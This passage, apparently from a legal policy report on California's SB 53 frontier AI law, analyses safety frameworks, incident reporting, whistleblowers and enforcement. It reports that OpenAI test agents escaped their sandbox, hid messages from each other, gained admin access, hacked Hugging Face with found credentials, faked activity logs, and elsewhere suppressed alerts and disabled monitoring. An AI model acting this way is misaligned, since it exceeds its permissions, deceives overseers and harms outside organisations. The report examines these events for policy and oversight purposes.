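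If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon and a rival's blocked only 50, OpenAI could cut its own to 60 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is the real constraint, and its strength depends on how much risk a second weakly safeguarded model would add. OpenAI could argue that it would add little because criminals already have the rival's model. A critic could answer that the two models may have different skills, or that the rival might withdraw its model. If other developers adopted the same clause and judged the added risk to be small, they could all gradually weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful company.

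Competitors' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this step publicly. So the group might accept a weaker safeguard because a rival's model is already available, without OpenAI formally invoking the exception.

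Anthropic has a stricter internal procedure for the same kind of reasoning. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the company's directors. If Anthropic also judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain how it compared itself with competitors and what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

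A company that put such a clause in the framework it publishes under SB 53 could lower its safeguards without departing from the framework. It wouldn't need to revise the framework, so it would have no duty to publish and justify a revision.

### More specific or vaguer since SB 53?

Anthropic's voluntary policy has become vaguer about when the company will stop and more specific about what it will publish. The four revisions between April and July 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April the company let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped promising the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance and now promises it only to the minimum of 200 readers. The company said that as it grew, some information had become too sensitive to share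 so widely.

OpenAI's framework is harder to classify because it predates SB 53. The April 2025 version removed the risk of mass persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a category for further research. It also gave more attention to models that might cause harm on their own inside the company. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, called the document "clearly better but underspecified". It objected that the passages on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because "sufficiently" could describe a 1 percent chance of failure or a 20 percent chance.

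OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and the first signs that Astra might be Critical (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that new monitoring examines every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed. OpenAI now requires it for any reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on a model at least as capable as its earlier Sol.

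This is far more precise than "sufficiently minimize", and an auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could check it. But OpenAI set it out in an announcement, so SB 53 doesn't oblige the company to keep it unless its compliance framework contains it too. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's precautions at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

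Competition is a more likely reason than SB 53 for Anthropic's decision to weaken its voluntary policy, though fear of lawsuits could have contributed. The change came eight weeks after the law took effect and fits the prediction that penalties encourage vague promises. But the law's duty to comply doesn't appear to cover the voluntary policy, and Anthropic had been moving toward flexibility since 2024. Other developers also preferred flexibility. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, draws the same conclusion from the light commitments that 20 AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, which left them free to make their own decisions.

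The compliance frameworks would give a better test of the law's effect, since a company can be fined for breaking them. But they are very new, and neither company has a version from before the law to compare them with. Two companies also cannot represent the whole industry, since Google, Meta and xAI may have made their promises stricter or looser over the same months.

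## How a broken commitment would come to light

A safety framework restrains a company only if somebody finds out when the company breaks it. SB 53 creates five ways a breach could come to light.

| Channel | Who sees the information | When | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency report | Everyone | By the day a model is released | Models the company never releases |
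| Incident report | OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Most events in which nobody is hurt |
| Summary of risk from internal use | OES staff with a need to know | Usually every three months | Risks the company hasn't assessed |
| Whistleblower's disclosure | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues | Whenever an employee comes forward | Breaches that no employee notices or dares to report |
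| Annual reports from 2027 | Everyone | Yearly | Company names and the details of each event |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best test of these channels so far, because it began inside a company the law covers and much of what happened is now public.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it didn't intend to release. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents running on these models began getting around the controls on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and, without being told to attack another company, broke into parts of its systems between 11 and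 13 July, partly by using login credentials they had found online. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says it saw suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* instead says that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. Even by OpenAI's own dates, it noticed the activity six days after the attack had ended.

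OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs. In late May one team observed agents leaving messages for each other on an internal software service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call team advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders took the software service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator access to it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before agents found another way out. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

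People inside OpenAI therefore knew about parts of the problem for weeks, but the public learned of it because the victim had been monitoring its own systems. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, disclosure would have depended on OpenAI alone.

### What outsiders can read

Comparing a company's framework with its transparency report has already led to one allegation. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputes the claim.

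The method doesn't work for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI would never have had to publish a transparency report on the research model behind most of the July attack. The company's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, so outsiders could read what it promised about those risks, but they would have had no second document showing whether it had kept the promise.

Journalists and independent researchers can fill some of the gap. Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July. According to Mission Local, the groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They could therefore describe how the agents behaved but not determine whether the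 company had kept its commitments.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the attack against the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, so an event that escapes it in one state escapes it in all three. Three of its four limbs clearly don't apply:

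- **Access to a model's weights** counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported an injury from the attack.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk** means harm on the scale that the Act treats as catastrophic. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the known damage was far smaller.
- **Loss of control** also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that isn't enough.

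The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions. First, the model must use deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether this condition was met, because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case that it was met became stronger in late August, when METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

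Second, the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the Act as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording supports them, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, while OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion would better fit another test KQED describes, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system.

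Third, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and caused limited financial loss falls far short of a mass-casualty event. But the phrase refers to the risk an event reveals and doesn't require any damage. Hundreds of agents that broke into a company together, without instructions, might do far more harm if they next targeted a hospital network. A company could defend either reading.

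OES read the reporting requirement narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the agency, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15-day reporting deadline was 4 August, so Snow spoke after the deadline but before METR published its evidence about the faked logs.

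Arnold and Llerena find this weakness in the definition as a whole. A company has to decide whether an event involved deception and increased the risk before it knows whether to report it, although reports are meant to help the state find that out. Newsom appears to accept that the definition is too narrow. His executive order of 18 September asked experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

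Neither OpenAI nor OES appears to have announced that the company filed a report anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. If OpenAI did file a report with OES, the public records law wouldn't entitle anyone to see it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

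Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and infiltrated three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either, or a similar one at Meta. With no reported deaths or injuries and no sign of a billion dollars in damage, only the law's provision on deception could apply. That provision doesn't cover a model that reaches the internet through a flaw in its sandbox without concealing anything from its developer.

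Many events may go unreported. According to Attorney General Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office obtained this admission while investigating the company, and he alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told CBS News that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address such activity.

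### Proposals for wider reporting

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's own software service, which would have been the more useful warning. OpenAI did separately ask for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. The state would also learn nothing from the monitoring unless companies had to report what they found.

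Arnold and Llerena would go further and make reporting depend on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. Companies would report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would report stolen weights and losses of control even when nobody was hurt. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full report later, while less urgent events could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to adjust the categories by regulation, since an event that is surprising this year may be well understood by next year.

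Their test is vaguer than a list of injuries, and a company could disagree with the state about what counts as unexpected. But a mistaken report would do little harm if the form stayed short, whereas a missed report could leave officials unaware of a danger that several companies share.

### What OES receives and what it can do

An incident report can be very brief. Under the Act, the OES form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. It can complete these four items without saying how long it took to notice the problem, whether it had seen similar events before, or whether it had followed its framework. Arnold and Llerena think officials need to know the first two, among other things. OpenAI could have completed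 all four items for the July attack without mentioning the warnings in May and June.

Members of the public can report through the same portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Hugging Face could have reported the attack there once it knew the source. But it would have had to explain why the event qualified, which depended on facts internal to OpenAI. OES also has no duty to review reports from the public.

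The confidential summaries of risk from internal use may also miss this kind of danger, because a large developer has to summarise only the assessments it actually makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty, without a minimum standard for the assessments, gives companies a reason to skip them or make them less rigorous. The summaries can also arrive late. If a company reported at the end of each quarter, OES would learn on 30 September about a risk the company had assessed on 8 July, twelve weeks earlier.

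OES may also have trouble passing the information on. The clause that lets it share incident reports with other parts of government doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk, and OES must restrict these to staff with "a specific need to know". The Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty, might therefore not see a summary suggesting that a company had departed from its framework, even though OES had it. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters for national security.

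How OES should sort the information it receives is still undecided. Ziosi and colleagues' Carnegie report lists the triage of incident information among the design choices California faces as it begins to carry out the law. Sorting will matter much more if the definition widens. If each of five large developers reported 80 losses of control a year, OES would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week. A small team could read that many, but it would need enough knowledge of AI to recognise that a minor event, such as agents leaving each other notes, might be the start of something serious.

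OES has gained at least some of that expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. The agency handles SB 53 reports through its cybersecurity centre, which should help it understand a hacking incident but not necessarily a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. One appointment is also little evidence that OES could check a developer's claims.

### Which employees the law protects

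Often only an employee could see a breach as it happens. For example, someone on OpenAI's response team might have thought on 27 June that the company should stop the evaluation. Whether SB 53 would protect them for reporting the company's decision depends on their job, what they disclose and whom they tell.

The Act's special protection covers only staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes a member of the response team, but not an engineer who maintains data storage and happens to notice the agents' messages. The whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also counts stolen weights that lead to property damage. This slightly widens the group of covered employees, but not the duty to report incidents to OES.

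The legislature dropped the protection for contractors, so the law doesn't cover an outside specialist hired to attack a company's safeguards, who may be one of the few people who know how brief the testing was. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the protections.

California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of law, so it and SB 53 fit together as follows.

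| Who reports | Protection for reporting a violation of SB 53 | Protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | SB 53 and the general statute | SB 53 |
| Other employee | General statute | Probably none |

SB 53's main addition is therefore to protect safety staff who report dangers that break no law, but only if the danger is catastrophic. The person on the response team would need reasonable cause to believe that escaped agents threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which might have been hard to show on 27 June. If the company had promised in its framework to stop a test in such circumstances, reporting would be easier, because the employee could report a violation without having to show any danger. Staff at a company with a vague framework like Birch's would have few violations to report.

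The protection also depends on who receives the report. The Act's list of recipients doesn't include OES, legislators, journalists or the public. Although OES collects incident reports, an employee who used its portal would have to rely on the general statute. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter calling for slower development, according to Mission Local, and nothing in SB 53's whistleblower chapter appears to protect them for signing it.

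Covered employees have strong remedies. They can sue a company that retaliates against them, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A court can order temporary relief, such as keeping an employee in their job, if it has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the whistleblower rules. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten colleagues into silence, and its order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins may also recover legal fees. The word "illusion" in Winshell's title is therefore too strong for covered employees, though it fits contractors fairly well.

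### Secrecy and public scrutiny

The legislature exempted all these reports from the public records law because their contents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. This secrecy can be reasonable. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI privately told the maker of its internal software service on 6 July about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. Publishing the flaw that day could have helped criminals attack other users of the software. Companies may also write more candidly if competitors can't read their reports, since an honest account of a failure can reveal how a system works.

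But secrecy also prevents most of the people who could check a company's claims from doing so. After OpenAI announced the attack, academics, independent researchers and employees of rival companies began asking how secure the sandbox had been and what instructions the models had received. Arnold and Llerena call this outside analysis invaluable. The governor's order, the state's lawsuit and OpenAI's own request for a stronger law all came after the public disclosure, and a confidential form with four answers might have led to none of them.

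Voluntary disclosure also draws more scrutiny to companies that admit problems than to those that stay silent. When KQED wrote about the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. Their competitors may have had better controls, worse monitoring, or less willingness to disclose. Requiring all developers to report such failures publicly would remove the advantage of staying silent.

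Much of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny concerns timing. The state could keep a report confidential until the companies involved had fixed the flaw, then publish the developer's name and a short account without the technical method. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate. Some information about biological weapons would still be dangerous after the delay, and some trade secrets would still be valuable, but companies could redact both.

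SB 53 gives the public much less information, only the anonymised annual totals from OES and similar totals from the Attorney General for whistleblowers' reports. With only about five large frontier developers, readers could easily guess which company was behind an unusual event, so OES may have to describe incidents in very general terms. It will also leave out any incident that nobody reported to it. If the first report gives a total of zero, readers will be unable to tell whether the year was safe, the definition was too narrow, or companies broke the law by not reporting incidents.

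## Enforcement: penalties, alleged violations and California's suit against OpenAI

If a broken commitment is discovered, someone with legal authority must still decide to act on it. No company appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by the start of December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. A watchdog group has accused OpenAI of several violations, and California has sued the company, but both of the state's claims are based on older laws.

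### Who can sue and what a court can order

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty in SB 53. A competitor, customer or watchdog that finds a breach can report or publicise it but can't ask a court to fine the company. The law firm Jenner & Block told clients to expect enforcement from Attorney General Rob Bonta (*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). In August 2026, Bonta announced that his office was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

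To win a penalty for a broken commitment, the Attorney General must show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework contained the commitment, and that the company broke it. He doesn't have to show that the company meant to break it or that anybody was hurt. A breach is easy to prove if the company promised a report by 1 March, but fairly hard to prove if it promised "appropriate safeguards". In a case about a false statement, the company can defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

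The court sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause provides no other remedy, so a judge can't use it to order the company to withdraw a model, run a test it skipped, or follow its framework in future.

The Unfair Competition Law could fill this gap, because it lets a court order a business to change its conduct. Its ban on "unlawful" practices covers breaches of other statutes. AB 2013, the training-data law that xAI is challenging, has no enforcement clause, so the Institute for Law & AI expects California to enforce it this way. SB 53 has an enforcement clause, and a company could argue that the legislature meant that clause to be the only way to enforce the law. The Attorney General could answer that SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

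Public nuisance law gives the state another way to sue. It targets conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A breach of one of the Act's duties | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Substantial and unreasonable interference with the public |
| Role of the company's promises | Central to a claim that it broke its framework | Central to a claim of deception | None needed |
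| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Order to change conduct | No | Yes | Yes |

### How much a fine can deter

A $1 million fine is small for any company that could face it. The penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2 percent of the company's revenue for the previous year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

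A company deciding whether to break a promise would compare its gain with the expected penalty, which is

*p* × *n* × *F*,

where *p* is the chance that the Attorney General discovers and proves the breach, *n* is the number of violations the court finds, and *F* is the average fine for each.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in an additional $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day. It promised in its framework to allow four weeks of outside testing before release. If it skips the tests, it gains four weeks of sales, worth about $153 million. If it has a 25 percent chance of paying the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, its expected penalty is $250,000, or a little over an hour of sales from the model. At the same odds, a court would have to impose the maximum fine for more than 600 violations before the expected penalty matched the gain.

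This overstates the gain somewhat, because revenue isn't profit and many customers would buy later. Even if the company gains only a fifth of the $153 million, the court would still need to find more than 120 violations. The Act doesn't define how to count them. A judge might count four weeks of missing tests as one violation, or count each promised test separately.

The fine is only part of what a company risks. Suppose the same developer would also spend $20 million on lawyers and lose 3 percent of its customers' spending for a year, or $600 million. Getting caught would then cost $621 million, including the $1 million fine. At a 25 percent chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $155 million, slightly more than the gain, so the company keeps its promise. The fine accounts for only $250,000 of that expected cost. Almost all the deterrence in this example comes from lost sales,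 and nobody knows whether customers would cut their spending that much over a safety test, especially if competing products were worse.

Investigators can also use subpoenas or the courts to force a company to hand over test logs and staff messages, which injured people or investors may then use in their own lawsuits. Bonta's investigation has already led OpenAI to admit that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. A court order can also cost a company more than any fine. If a judge barred the developer in the example from releasing its next model for four weeks, and that model was worth as much as the previous one, the delay would cancel out what the company gained by skipping the tests.

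### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, made the first public accusation of an SB 53 violation in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and had classified it as its first with High capability in cybersecurity. The group's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The group alleged that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

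*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording of its own document ambiguous. The company argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

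If a judge read the framework as The Midas Project does, the state would need to prove little more than that the model was classified as High and lacked the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to prove that the model was autonomous enough to require them. Much of the evidence for that would come from OpenAI's own tests.

SB 53 doesn't say who should benefit from unclear wording in a framework. Under California contract law, if wording remains ambiguous, judges interpret it against the party that wrote it, and the legislature asked courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. Both points favour the state. OpenAI could reply that it is unfair to punish anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was uncertain. If a court accepted that argument, companies would have another reason to write vague frameworks.

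If OpenAI thought the sentence was unclear, it could also have avoided the dispute by adding the condition about autonomy before the release and publishing the change soon afterwards, which SB 53 allows. The episode therefore shows that a company can make a release lawful with little effort, but also that it can fail to do so.

Fortune suggested the case could lead to millions of dollars in fines and become the first test of the law. Bonta does not appear to have acted on it.

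### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, and by September The Midas Project was accusing the company of ignoring it. The framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the framework as a promise to place each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

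For loss of control, such a label would show how well a model can deceive people and evade monitoring. A Tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow situations that testers have set up. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably determine whether the model is evading human control.

According to Forlini, OpenAI published no tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times during the year.

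OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It pointed to the findings in its system cards and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed all these models under that older framework and classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

This answer works better for some risks than for others, because the two documents only partly overlap.

| Risk | Tiers in the Governance Framework | Nearest levels in the Preparedness Framework |
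|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | High and Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three, focused on biological and chemical threats | High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None, apart from AI self-improvement |

The upper two biological and chemical tiers use almost the same definitions as High and Critical. Tier 3 for cyberattacks likewise describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A reader who knew Astra was Critical in cybersecurity could reasonably infer it was also Tier 3, so omitting the label concealed little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't define tiers for manipulation, which weakens that part of the accusation. The serious omission is for loss of control,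 because OpenAI had defined tiers for it and the older framework has no real substitute.

Whether the omission broke a promise depends on two passages. The first commits OpenAI to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it considerable discretion. The second describes OpenAI reviewing the tiers for every category before accepting the remaining risk from a model. Both passages concern internal decisions, not publication, but SB 53 separately requires the transparency report to summarise the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments.

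So if OpenAI placed Astra in a tier for loss of control, it would have to explain why the tier wasn't one of those results. If it didn't, it would have to argue that using the tiers wasn't appropriate or practicable, or that it had reviewed them without choosing one. The allegation is plausible, but a court could accept any of these explanations.

OpenAI's documentation for Astra does discuss whether people can control and direct the model, and it describes a system that monitors misaligned behaviour in real time, according to the Romanian news site Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. The Midas Project objects that, unless OpenAI publishes the tier, outsiders can't tell whether these precautions are the ones the framework requires. However, the framework's section on mitigations doesn't assign specific safeguards to each tier. OpenAI only promises to tailor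 its measures to each model "as appropriate", so publishing the tier would have shown readers how dangerous OpenAI thought Astra was, but not what the company then had to do.

The possible fine again depends on how a court counts violations. The maximum would be $1 million if the court found one continuing failure, $3 million if it counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $9 million if it counted one for each of the three categories with defined tiers in each release. With revenue of $20 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $9 million in about four hours.

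### Which of OpenAI's documents binds it

OpenAI states in its Governance Framework that the document "is our Frontier AI Framework" under California's Act, which seems to make it the binding text since May 2026. A lawyer could argue that some promises in the Preparedness Framework are legally binding too, because OpenAI also says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and introduced the Governance Framework as applying relevant parts of its earlier approach to specific legal duties.

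The choice matters most for a model as capable as Astra. OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model, but the mitigation section of the Governance Framework contains no such promise for Tier 3. In that section, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its promise to halt was therefore legally binding if SB 53 covers both documents, and voluntary if it doesn't.

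On the missing tiers, it helps OpenAI if assessments under the Preparedness Framework count as compliance, but in a dispute about the promise to halt, it would help the company if SB 53 didn't cover that framework at all. A judge might not let OpenAI take both positions. Either way, the ban on misleading statements would still apply, so OpenAI couldn't falsely claim to be following the older framework when describing how it manages catastrophic risk.

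SB 53 had required OpenAI to have a framework since 1 January, but the Governance Framework did not yet exist when the February dispute began. If the Preparedness Framework served as the required framework, its commitments were binding when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to point to another published document covering the ten required topics. In its reported defence, OpenAI disputed the Preparedness Framework's meaning but did not deny that it was binding.

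### What California alleges against OpenAI

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation oversees.

The suit includes no separate claim under SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. Bonta could use a breach of SB 53 to show that OpenAI's practices were "unlawful" under the first law, but neither the caption nor the complaint's introduction names the Act. The Los Angeles Times describes the alleged practices as "unfair" or "fraudulent", claims that don't require a breach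 of SB 53.

SB 53 would have been awkward to use here for several reasons. OES had decided that the attack wasn't reportable. OpenAI's Governance Framework applies to internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight, so OpenAI may have promised little about a research model being tested. Winning under the Act's penalty clause also wouldn't have let a judge change how OpenAI runs its tests.

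In the complaint's introduction, the California Attorney General calls several of OpenAI's assurances misleading. OpenAI allegedly told customers and the public that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage;
- it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

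Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models, broke "its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the Associated Press, he also cites two OpenAI reports. In early October, the company disclosed that agents inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

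Some of these assurances would be easier to prove false than others. If OpenAI promised constant oversight and nobody was watching for several hours, the promise was false. Whether monitoring is "robust" is much more a matter of opinion, and OpenAI could point out that its monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in June. Bonta could answer that monitoring isn't robust if staff see a warning and let the test continue.

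In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that unsafe testing could hurt companies, public bodies and people online more than it helps society, according to IBTimes UK. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he cites incidents involving software repositories, other websites and foreign government databases. IBTimes UK reports that one of these incidents, in June 2026, involved non-public data from Australian government websites.

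Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his claim that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI had promised to provide information about the attack and its response when it received the September subpoena. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to settle this disagreement, since a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it if it refuses.

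Bonta is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, return money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender the profits from it, and pay $2,500 each for every proven violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half of one maximum fine under SB 53. If it counted a million customers who had received a misleading assurance, the penalties could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant.

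A court order could matter more than the penalties. A judge might require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or have people watch certain experiments continuously. OpenAI would have to meet a minimum level of care that it hadn't chosen, a requirement the legislature deliberately left out of SB 53.

OpenAI says the state seems to have singled it out for a problem that all the major developers have found, CBS News reported. Pusateri said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a way to identify when agents act against its instructions or goals. If other developers have the same problem, OpenAI may find it easier to argue that its testing met the industry's normal level of care, but that wouldn't excuse a misleading statement about its own safeguards.

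The state hasn't proved any of its claims, and no court has ruled on them. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI appears not to have filed a formal answer by the end of November.

### Whether California needed SB 53

One can read the suit as evidence that California could do without SB 53. In its most serious case yet against an AI developer, the state used laws that apply to any business, whatever its revenue or computing power. Those laws apply even when there is no danger of mass casualties, and a judge can use them to make a company change its conduct.

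Florida, which isn't among the three states with frontier transparency laws, has also sued OpenAI. Its June 2026 complaint brings claims of deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The suit concerns harm to ChatGPT users rather than escaped agents, but it shows that a state can challenge a developer's safety claims without a special statute.

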